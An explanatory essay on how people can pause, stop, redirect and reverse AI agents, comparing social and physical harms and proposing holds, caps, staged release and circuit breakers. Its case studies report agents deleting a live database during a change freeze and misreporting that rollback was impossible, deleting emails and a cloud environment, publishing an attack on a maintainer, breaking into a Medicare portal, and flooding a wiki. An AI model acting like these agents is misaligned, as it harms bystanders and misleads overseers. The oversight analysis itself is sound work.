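Only the step of stopping the agent failed. PC Gamer reports that another user told Yue the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Her screenshots show "do not do that" and longer messages that included the word, but never the word alone. If that user was right, the agent had a working stop command, but its owner didn't know the exact wording. People under pressure can forget exact wording, which is a good reason to provide a stop button.

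Her original safeguard failed for a related reason. It was a sentence in the agent's instructions, so the agent could lose it like any other text. A permission setting that blocked deletion would have stayed in force after compaction.

The case also shows how unreliable incident records can be. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is based on one press report, and the editors created the entry almost four months after the event. According to its title, the agent "tried to delete" the emails, while Wang and colleagues describe more than 200 irreversible deletions. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that, less than two weeks after Yue's post, a speaker at a technology conference said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

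### The database that came back

In 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was over. By the agent's own account, it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", which was too fast for even an attentive person to stop.

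Lemkin had much longer to repair the damage, but he nearly missed the chance while trying to understand what had happened. When he asked the agent about restoring the data, it wrongly replied that a rollback would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had relied on that answer, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that he could have restored. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

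A deployer should therefore check what an agent has done using sources outside the agent, such as the database's log or the list of backups. The charity would open its social media account to see which posts are public instead of asking the agent to list them.

### The thirteen-hour outage

Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage at the company's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, and it chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. Customers lost the service for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve the change.

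Amazon disputes the explanation and blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access rights. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company describes the event as extremely limited, since it affected one cloud-spending tracker for customers in one region. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

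The two accounts agree that the change went ahead without review by a second person, a checkpoint that should have given someone time to object. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

After the deletion, restoring the service was the slow part, and stopping Kiro would not have brought the old environment back. Neither account includes when engineers noticed the problem, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 13 hours they spent understanding it and how much they spent rebuilding.

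### Pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing

These cases involve different kinds of intervention, which people often lump together as an "off switch". There are four to tell apart:

- Pausing suspends the agent's work so that it can resume later.
- Redirecting changes what the agent is working towards without abandoning the job.
- Stopping ends the job.
- Reversing undoes what the agent has already done.

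The first three affect only what the agent does next. If 14 false posts are already public, pausing the agent prevents more, but someone still has to delete those 14. Yue needed to stop an agent, Lemkin needed to undo what an agent had done, and neither remedy would have worked in the other case.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann explains that a stop button alone is not enough because people hesitate to press it if restarting the system is slow and expensive. Instead, they let a doubtful process continue or work around it. Some truck drivers, for example, switch off automatic braking where cars join the motorway, then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the braking system for a short time and then turns it back on automatically.

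Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes like this one. He calls a permanent change a reconfiguration, which may be better if people keep making the same intervention. He ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take. The charity examples are invented.

| Level | What the person does | At the charity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process for a while | Pauses posting until noon |
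| 2 | Takes over in detail, or changes a single decision | Answers the comments herself for an afternoon |
| 3 | Temporarily changes the data, thresholds or rules | Has the agent skip comments about a news story today |
| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Tries a stricter rule and watches which replies it affects |
| 5 | Makes a temporary change that takes effect later | Bars jokes during next month's memorial week |
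| 6 | Changes several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Delays the mailing and the advertisements while staff correct a post |

The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann did not test it in an experiment. It still suggests a sensible order for an emergency. A pause takes little thought, so the manager can pause the agent first and work out the harder changes while nothing new is going out. Automatic resumption suits a pause for a minute's silence, but it is risky after a false accusation, when the agent should stay paused until someone has found the cause.

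Agents don't always adjust correctly when a user redirects them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six strong models by interrupting long tasks on realistic websites to add, revise or withdraw a requirement. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions or failed to account for what they had already changed on the site. If the manager tells the agent halfway through a campaign that the venue has moved, she should check that the next few posts give the new location.

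*Revisable by Design* proposes a method for handling instructions that change partway through a task. The software finds the earliest completed step that conflicts with the new instruction, rolls the work back to that point and continues from there. In tests, the results were as good as those from starting over, and the method wasted at most about a tenth as much finished work. It works only if the agent can undo the steps taken since that point. For example, an agent can easily revise a draft that names an event's old venue, but if it has already emailed the draft to supporters, it can only send a correction.

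Stopping an agent can also be incomplete because, as Perez warns, control over it is often divided, and a stop in one place leaves the activity running in another. If the charity's agent has already placed ten posts in a scheduling tool and started an advertisement, shutting down the agent does not cancel the posts or the advertisement. The manager needs a list of every service where the agent's work can continue after it is shut down, and enough access to stop that work in each one.

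Current law gives her little guidance on the rest of the procedure. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. The charity can settle these points itself in a page of instructions. The instructions should tell staff to save a copy of each bad post before deleting it, because they will need the exact wording to publish a correction and find everyone who repeated it.

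## How social and informational harms differ from physical ones

The charity's staff can follow a page of instructions to halt the agent, but how much this helps depends on the kind of harm. Physical harm is injury to people or damage to things. Social harm affects reputations, privacy and relationships, and informational harm leaves people with false beliefs or makes reliable information harder to find. An outreach agent is much more likely to embarrass, expose or mislead people than to injure them, unlike a car or a power plant, which can kill.

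The table shows how the harms usually compare, though every row has exceptions.

| | Physical harm | Social and informational harm |
|---|---|---|
| When it becomes visible | Usually at once | Often only when someone complains or investigates |
| How it spreads | Distance and energy limit it | People and software copy it |
| Who is hurt | Mostly people nearby | Anyone the content names, exposes or misleads |
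| Whether people can undo it | Sometimes, by repair or healing | They can delete the content, but not what readers know |
| Whether people agree that it is harm | Usually | Often not |
| Whether small acts add up | Sometimes, as with pollution | Often, even if each act looks harmless |

A false post can be harder to notice and contain than a car crash. Everyone nearby knows at once when a car hits a wall, but a false post looks just like a true one. If a charity's AI agent posts a false accusation against a landlord, the landlord may hear about it from a neighbour, after other people have copied it to sites where the charity can't remove it.

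Informational harm can be harder to undo than physical harm. A broken window is easy to replace, but once 5,000 supporters have read a donor's medical history, nobody can make them forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore always classify disclosure as irreversible.

People also intervene more slowly when they disagree about whether something is harmful. Staff will readily agree that a broken leg is bad, but they may disagree about whether a post is defamation, fair criticism or a poor joke. A manager who isn't sure that a post is harmful will take longer to delete it.

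An episode on a German wiki shows how small acts add up. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A reviewer who saw only one post on such an inactive wiki would probably have ignored it. The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

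### A vacuum cleaner and a chatbot

Williams and Yampolskiy, who named the four conditions for timely intervention, also rated two real systems, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the chatbot Tay. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to make light conversation. Users manipulated it into producing hate speech, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

| | Roomba | Tay |
|---|---|---|
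| Time delay | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability, 0 to 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Time between human checks | Weeks | Minutes |
| Correctability, 0 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum damage | $200 | Loss of reputation |
| Accident risk | Medium | Catastrophic, the top class |
| Potential damage to others | Low | Low |

The machines act equally fast, but Tay got far more attention. Its operators were probably watching all the time, and it had scripted replies for controversial subjects. But the operators couldn't read every message, and the public noticed the hate speech before they did.

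The biggest difference is in correctability. A Roomba's owner can reset it or sweep the floor by hand. Tay scores only 2 on Williams and Yampolskiy's scale, although they say that withdrawing it had no practical downside, which should give it a high score. The low score makes more sense if it also reflects the posts that people had already read, but Williams and Yampolskiy don't give this reason.

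The last two rows of the table come from different calculations, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Accident risk depends on how tightly the AI is connected to other things and how complex their interactions are. A social network is high on both, so Tay is in the top class. Potential damage to others depends on how much physical energy the system uses and on the "knowledge gap", which is how far people's use of a technology exceeds their understanding of it. Tay produced only text, so its energy level is low. Combined with a medium knowledge gap, this gives it the same damage rating as the vacuum cleaner.

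Energy is a sensible measure for industrial accidents, because a chemical plant can do more damage than a toaster. The harm a message does depends much more on who reads it and what they do next. Williams and Yampolskiy evidently saw this problem, since they describe Tay's damage potential as high and recommend that a person check every tweet before it goes out. They also warn that losses to reputation and information quality have real effects, but their table had no way to represent such harms.

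The error also affects who counts as a victim. Tay's rating covers only damage to the system's own staff and users, although hate speech can hurt people who have never used the chatbot. The framework requires an ethics committee if a system could do significant damage to bystanders or future generations, but Tay's rating would not trigger that requirement. Williams and Yampolskiy still recommend an ethics board for Tay, but they do so because of its autonomy. The "maximum damage" row has a similar gap, since the reputation it refers to is Microsoft's.

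These two researchers' judgements of a few cases show what a deployer should check before borrowing an industrial scale, but not how often such scales go wrong. The charity could score reach instead of energy. It would ask how many people would receive a message and whether it could get a correction to the same people. A reply about parking would then score low, and a mailing that names a private person would score high.

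### When an online action does physical harm

The energy scale can also understate physical danger. Williams and Yampolskiy apply it to HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They estimate that its control of life support could cause at most $10 billion in damage and four deaths. The potential damage to others still gets the same low rating as the Roomba's, because life support uses little energy and engineers understand it well.

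Online actions can also cause physical harm, even when they are only a few lines of text. If an agent deletes a hospital's medication records or sends a command that shuts down an electrical substation, patients may be in danger within minutes. The contrast between informational and physical harm then mostly disappears, because the harm is visible and local, people agree that it is harm, and restoring the records doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong dose.

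An agent that only writes text can still cause physical harm. If a charity's outreach agent posts the wrong address for a night shelter during a freezing week, people could be stuck outside in the cold. A deployer therefore has to work out what people and machines will do because of an agent's actions.

Estimates for physical machines can be wrong too. After Williams and Yampolskiy rated the Roomba, they learned that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. The accident was worse than they had thought possible.

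### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, according to his account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up the library. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him by name.

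| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February, evening | The agent begins 59 hours of continuous activity |
| 11 February | Eight hours in, it publishes the attack |
| By 12 February | It posts an apology, and Shambaugh publishes his own account |
| Over the next few days | A news site publishes invented quotations from Shambaugh, then retracts the article |
| Mid-February | The deployer comes forward anonymously |

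The attack accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's post without his reply or the full discussion. His count is informal, but it shows how hard it can be to get people to agree that a post is harmful.

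A second falsehood followed when the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* covers the retraction and warns that people are overhyping such agents. Shambaugh had already worried about what another agent would do if it found the attack. In a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, he expects a person who finds it to ask him about it or look up the original discussion.

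When the deployer came forward, they described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They say they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. In their account, which Shambaugh reproduces, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent told them about a comment on its work. After it reported the angry reaction to its post, they told it to "act more professional".

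The agent's instructions included a personality file with lines directing it to have strong opinions and not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the deployer doesn't know when some of the lines appeared. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training.

Nobody can confirm the deployer's story, but whether it is true makes little difference to Shambaugh's reputation. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, also thinks an OpenClaw agent could have done this alone, but notes that a person could easily have prompted it.

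The deployer's one precaution was to run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the deployer's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about.

The deployer was also the only person who could stop the agent, and left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh could only appeal in public for the deployer to get in touch. The agent's apology didn't undo the attack, because the original post stayed online.

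Shambaugh thinks his own account has protected his reputation "for now". But he was unusually well prepared, since he knew how such agents worked and had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites. He also had hours to spend on a reply the same day. An ordinary supporter of the charity would probably have none of these advantages.

### The Medicare breach that nobody saw

The Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, took much longer to come to light. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports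 in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The timeline below follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents and uses Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
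| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |

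A burglar who climbs through a window leaves broken glass, but staff at Services Australia apparently did not notice an AI agent's breach for almost 12 weeks. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that. A stop button would not have helped, because the agent had finished before anyone knew about the breach.

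OpenAI told the Australian government that it needed the time after August for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts is reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning first. Anyone who found the flaw could run commands on the server without a password, and the agency could not fix it without knowing about it.

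People could reasonably disagree about how much harm the agent did. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. On a scale that counts only injuries or stolen records, the breach would score close to zero. The deputy prime minister still called it "utterly unacceptable", and the government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that three other government systems may have been affected. People who depend on a public health service also have an interest in knowing who has accessed its computers, even if nothing was taken.

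### How quickly false claims spread and corrections follow

The charity's posts would harm people in a more ordinary way, by spreading something false. Some of the best evidence on how well corrections work comes from X, formerly Twitter, where users write fact-checking notes on misleading posts. A note appears under the post only if enough other users with differing views rate it helpful.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covers misleading posts from October 2022 to June 2024. It matched posts that had a visible note with similar posts that didn't, then compared how reposting changed. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) covers posts from March to June 2023. It compared each post that had a note with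 an artificial post, made by combining several posts without notes to match the noted post's history before the note appeared.

| | Chuai and colleagues | Slaughter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the data | 237,180 | 40,078 |
| Reduction in reposts after the note appeared | 61.2% | 46.1% |
| Reduction in all reposts, including earlier ones | 14.9% | 11.6% |

The studies cover overlapping periods on one platform, so they aren't fully independent. However, they use different methods and agree on the main result, that notes work well once they appear but prevent only a small part of the total spread.

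Most Community Notes arrive too late. In Chuai and colleagues' data, posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half the reposts they received in their first 36 hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research on the notes, cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes appear before a post has reached half of its spread.

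A rough calculation shows why the delay matters so much:

share of reposts prevented = share still to come × reduction after the correction

A correction that reduces subsequent reposts by 61.2% prevents about 31% of the total if half of the reposts have already happened (0.5 × 0.612). Chuai and colleagues estimated that showing every note two hours after the post would have prevented 52.3% of reposts. They found no significant effect when notes appeared more than 24 hours after the post.

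Notes have even less effect on how many people see a post. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes reduced total views by 5.5%, from an average of 2.89 million to 2.73 million. Neither study measured whether readers believed the posts or changed their minds after reading a note.

Researchers also disagree about whether false news spreads differently from true news. As Slaughter and colleagues explain, an earlier study found that false stories travelled further than true ones and passed through longer chains of people. A later analysis of the same data found that the chains looked alike when the stories compared had reached similar numbers of people. False stories still reached more people overall, but they seem to have spread in much the same way as true ones.

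Part of the delay in correcting misleading posts comes from getting people to agree. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours. Voting never settled 87.9% of the notes because too few people rated them. Some of these notes may have been wrong or unnecessary, so not every post they addressed necessarily deserved a correction.

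Readers usually object well before a Community Note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of posts that later displayed a note had at least one fact-checking reply within two hours. But a single such reply is a poor warning sign, because 79.4% of a comparison group of posts that never received a note also had one. The number of replies is more informative. By the time a first note typically appeared, the median post that later displayed a note had 15.5 fact-checking replies, compared with four in the comparison group.

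The charity could therefore have software alert the manager when several people dispute the same post. Its audience is much smaller than those in the studies, so it would need a lower threshold, perhaps two or three replies. In the earlier example of the landlord, the charity took 200 minutes to delete the false posts and publish a correction. If its posts spread at the rate that Chuai and colleagues found, less than half of the sharing would have happened by then. If the agent had published at midnight and nobody had looked until 8 a.m., more than half would have happened before anyone could respond.

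### The people who notice first

In several of these cases, outsiders noticed the problem first. Twitter users saw Tay's hate speech before Microsoft did, Shambaugh read the attack on himself before the deployer had, and outside researchers made the wiki posts public. None of them could stop the agent, so oversight that gives controls only to the deployer leaves out the people most likely to see the harm early.

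These people need to know that they are dealing with an agent and who is responsible for it. Shambaugh calls for rules that make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules. Model developers may be unable to do this. MJ Rathbun's deployer switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, was in a better position.

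An owner can be traced without being publicly named. Shambaugh found clues to the deployer's location but kept them private because he didn't want to encourage a witch hunt. A platform could hold the deployer's details and pass on complaints, much as a licensing office knows who owns a car without printing the name on the number plate. Malicious deployers would try to avoid registering, so this would mostly help with careless ones.

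A person also has to read the complaints. Writing to the agent isn't enough, since MJ Rathbun's deployer had told it to answer for itself. An official address can fail too, as the Medicare case shows. The prime minister blamed OpenAI for using a public mailbox, but the agency had set up that mailbox for security warnings, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours.

Finally, people need a way to contest what an agent has done. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, distinguish this from keeping a log. A log is only evidence, and someone must have the authority to judge a complaint and order a correction. They suggest that an affected person may need only four pieces of information:

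- the action that involved them;
- the authority the agent claimed for it;
- the organisation responsible;
- how to get it corrected.

Shi and DiFranzo looked for such arrangements in 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers and mostly technical and policy material among the rest. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents, but only two clearly described how to recover from a bad action, and only one described how someone could challenge it. They chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample doesn't represent all agents. Companies may also have procedures they don't publish, though these are of little use to someone like the landlord, who can't find them.

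The charity could provide most of this at almost no cost. It could state in its profile that an agent writes some of the posts, and put a reference number and a staff member's phone number in each email. When the landlord's daughter called, the manager could then find the exact post and everything based on it. The charity shouldn't let every complaint stop the agent automatically, because one hostile stranger could then shut it down in the middle of an appeal. A complaint should instead reach the manager as an urgent alert, and she should have to answer the person who made it.

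### Whether most errors are too mild to matter

Some people would object that these cases are exceptional. They would argue that most online errors are small, such as a wrong opening time or a clumsy sentence, and can be fixed in a minute, so requiring approval for every post would take more work than it saves.

Good evidence supports part of this argument. The agent in the Medicare case apparently took no personal data, and Shambaugh's reply worked. Readers on X often challenge misleading posts within two hours, and Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note nearly doubled the odds that people would delete their own posts. Shi and DiFranzo also reject constant approval, and would save people's attention for actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect outsiders.

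A simple calculation can help to decide which actions need approval. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the probability that a reviewer catches the problem, *H* the cost of the harm and *R* the cost of the review. Approval is worth its cost if:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R*

The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the manager's time costs $30 an hour and that she catches half of all harmful actions.

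| | Routine reply | Post naming a private person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Cost of the harm | $20 | $10,000 |
| Expected saving from review | 1 cent | $50 |
| Time to review | 33 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Cost of review | About 28 cents | $2.50 |

The objection is right about the routine reply, where review costs about 28 times what it saves, but not about the post that names someone, where review saves 20 times what it costs. The cost of a damaged reputation is hard to estimate, but reviewing that post would still save more than it costs even if the true figure were only a tenth of the estimate.

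The calculation treats each action separately, so every one of the 17,000 wiki posts might pass. The charity would have to apply it to a day's or a week's output as well. The calculation also gives the wrong answer if the deployer counts only its own losses in *H*. The attack on Shambaugh did almost no harm to the agent's anonymous deployer, so by that measure reviewing the post would not have been worth the time.

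People who call an error correctable should also count the work of correcting it. Shambaugh spent hours writing his reply, and volunteers on X write and rate Community Notes for free. If the charity saves five minutes by not checking a post, the landlord may have to spend a week explaining to tenants and neighbours that he isn't a fraud.

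## Delays, limits and automatic stops for when people are too slow

The charity can't get its outreach manager to intervene much faster, but it can slow the agent down, limit what it does, or have software stop it. There are five methods for doing this, and each changes part of the earlier calculation, in which the number of harmful actions is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the intervention time.

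| Device | Example at the charity | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Holding period | A post waits in a queue before it goes live | Gives people time before the harm begins |
| Cap | The agent sends at most 40 replies in 24 hours | Limits the total, however late anyone notices |
| Staged release | A mailing goes to 250 supporters first | Limits how many people a fault reaches before someone reports it |
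| Expiring permission | Permission to post ends at 5 p.m. | Limits how long the agent can run without a person |
| Automatic pause | Posting stops when two readers dispute a post | Lets software do the noticing |

### Holding periods

A holding period delays an action's effect so that someone can cancel the action first. For example, the charity can cancel a payment during the hold instead of having to persuade the recipient to return the money. Unlike an approval gate, a hold lets the action go ahead if nobody objects.

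The hold has to cover the whole intervention time, including the wait until someone next looks. If the manager checks the queue every four hours and needs 15 minutes to respond, the hold should last four and a quarter hours. With a one-hour hold, she would have to look within the first 45 minutes to respond in time, which would happen for only about 19% of posts (45/240). The hold should also count only working hours, or a post queued at 6 p.m. will go out at 10:15 p.m. before anyone has seen it.

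She may also look at a bad post and miss the problem. If she has a probability *p* of spotting it at each check, and the hold covers *k* checks, her chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

When *p* is one half, one check catches 50% of bad posts and two catch 75%. This assumes the checks are independent, which is optimistic, because a manager who finds a false claim plausible at noon will probably still find it plausible at 4 p.m.

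A hold is useless if it starts after the action has taken effect. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint that appears after payment or message delivery "records consent too late". They could clearly see where the checkpoints were in only six of the 63 documents they examined. A deployer who can't tell from a product's documentation where the checkpoint is can queue a message to a test address and see when it arrives.

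### Caps on rate, audience and spending

A cap works even if nobody notices the fault. In the earlier overnight example, an agent that posted six times an hour published 46 or 47 more posts, on average, before anyone stopped it. With a cap of six posts a day, it would have stopped after an hour. Knight Capital had no automatic limit on its losses.

A cap can fail because of how it is counted. If a daily cap of six posts resets at midnight, the agent can publish six just before midnight and six more just after. Counting over any 24-hour period prevents this. A cap on audience should count people rather than messages, so that the agent can't get around it by sending to many small batches of people.

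Caps do little to prevent harm that takes only one action. A single post that falsely accuses a landlord of fraud fits within any useful limit on posting.

### Staged release

Software companies often release an update to a few users first. The charity could likewise send a mailing to a few supporters, wait a day for complaints, and then send it to the rest. If each reader has a probability *q* of reporting a fault, the chance of at least one report from *n* readers is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

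If one reader in 200 would report a misleading sentence, a first group of 50 has a 22% chance of producing a report, while a group of 250 has a 71% chance. The charity should choose the group at random, because a fault that affects only one town's supporters won't appear if the group includes none of them. The wait also has to be long enough for people to open the email.

Staged release works well for mistakes like broken links and clumsy jokes, but it is a poor safeguard for a donor's medical history, because even 250 people are far too many to see it.

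### Expiring permissions and automatic pauses

An ordinary permission lasts until someone withdraws it. If the agent's permission to post instead expires at 5 p.m. each day, the manager has to renew it the next morning. If she is ill and nobody renews it, the agent can't post, whereas a stop button would do nothing until someone pressed it. The expiry must also cover posts waiting in a scheduling tool. It limits how long the agent runs unattended, but the manager may start renewing the permission out of habit, so a renewal doesn't prove that anyone has checked the agent's work.

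An automatic pause responds to a pattern, such as an unusual number of posts or a sudden rise in supporters unsubscribing. The automatic reviewers used with coding agents judge each request separately and could miss such a pattern. A pause shortens the time to notice a fault from hours to perhaps a minute, but only if the fault affects something the software measures, so a false post that readers enjoy may never trigger it.

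The software can also respond in stages, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend in the Singapore Consensus. This makes acting early less risky, because a mistaken slowdown is much less disruptive than a mistaken shutdown.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known test of an automatic pause took place in E-mini trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The E-mini is an electronically traded futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official investigation by two US regulators, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises in more detail. All times below are New York time.

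| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | An investment firm's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | Fast trading programs that had bought some of the contracts start selling them |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These programs trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, while the price falls 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading |
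| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon recovers |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to normal |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. As the fast programs passed contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, and the selling program sped up. It finished in 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

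The program's rate limit therefore rose with activity that the program was helping to cause. The charity would make the same mistake if it capped its agent at one reply per comment, because 400 angry comments would allow 400 replies. A cap of 40 replies a day would stay the same however many people commented.

The exchange's software paused trading when it detected that a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price outside a set range. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back and leading to the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also considered the pause effective. No one can test what would have happened without the pause, so the main evidence is that prices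 steadied as soon as trading resumed.

In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie accepts that five seconds was enough but is uneasy about how little time it gave people, remarking that he needs that long to blow his nose. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of a committee that examined the crash thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

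A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, and some had staff with a stop button on their screens. After the sudden fall, so many firms stopped trading at once that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left, and the remaining offers were placeholders that nobody expected to use. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent, and Sotheby's rose from about $33 to $99,999.99. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

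Each firm had good reason to stop, since its staff couldn't tell whether the prices were real. But the firms paused separately, which took buyers and sellers out of markets that were still running. The exchange's pause, by contrast, had stopped everyone in one market together and then reopened it in an orderly way.

### How market circuit breakers work now

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the fall did not trigger them. Regulators soon added a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The current rules appear in the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*.

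| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20%, at any time of the trading day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| A share reaches the edge of its price band and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |

A price band extends a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Trades outside the band can't go through even before a pause begins, so the rule combines a cap with an automatic stop. The 15-second wait prevents a pause when the price quickly corrects itself. Market-wide halts are rare, but the broker TD Ameritrade counted four days in March 2020 that had one.

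Exchanges have chosen different protections for overnight trading, which five of them are due to start on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of about 20% for most shares between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with no automatic pauses. An exchange can still halt a share if necessary, but the halt lasts until the overnight session ends, when more people are likely to be trading. The charity could likewise set fixed limits at night and allow no restart until staff return.

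### Why nobody can pause the internet

An exchange can pause trading because it runs the computer that matches buyers with sellers. The price also gives it a clear warning sign, and it can cancel bad trades afterwards. MacKenzie points out that stopping trouble was already harder across the roughly fifty linked venues that traded American shares at the time. Regulators could at least make all those venues follow the same rules.

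The internet has no computer that can halt it the way an exchange's computer can halt trading. Once readers have copied a false accusation, other people control the copies. No single number measures whether a claim is false or cruel. Halting the whole internet would also cut off hospitals, emergency warnings and any correction of the accusation.

A platform can suspend an account, an email service can stop a mailing, and a model provider can cut off an agent. These pauses are closer to a trading firm's stop button than to an exchange's, because each affects only what one organisation controls. For example, no single model provider could have been sure of stopping MJ Rathbun. Bengio and colleagues note that a Chinese safety framework already calls for "circuit breakers" in highly autonomous AI systems.

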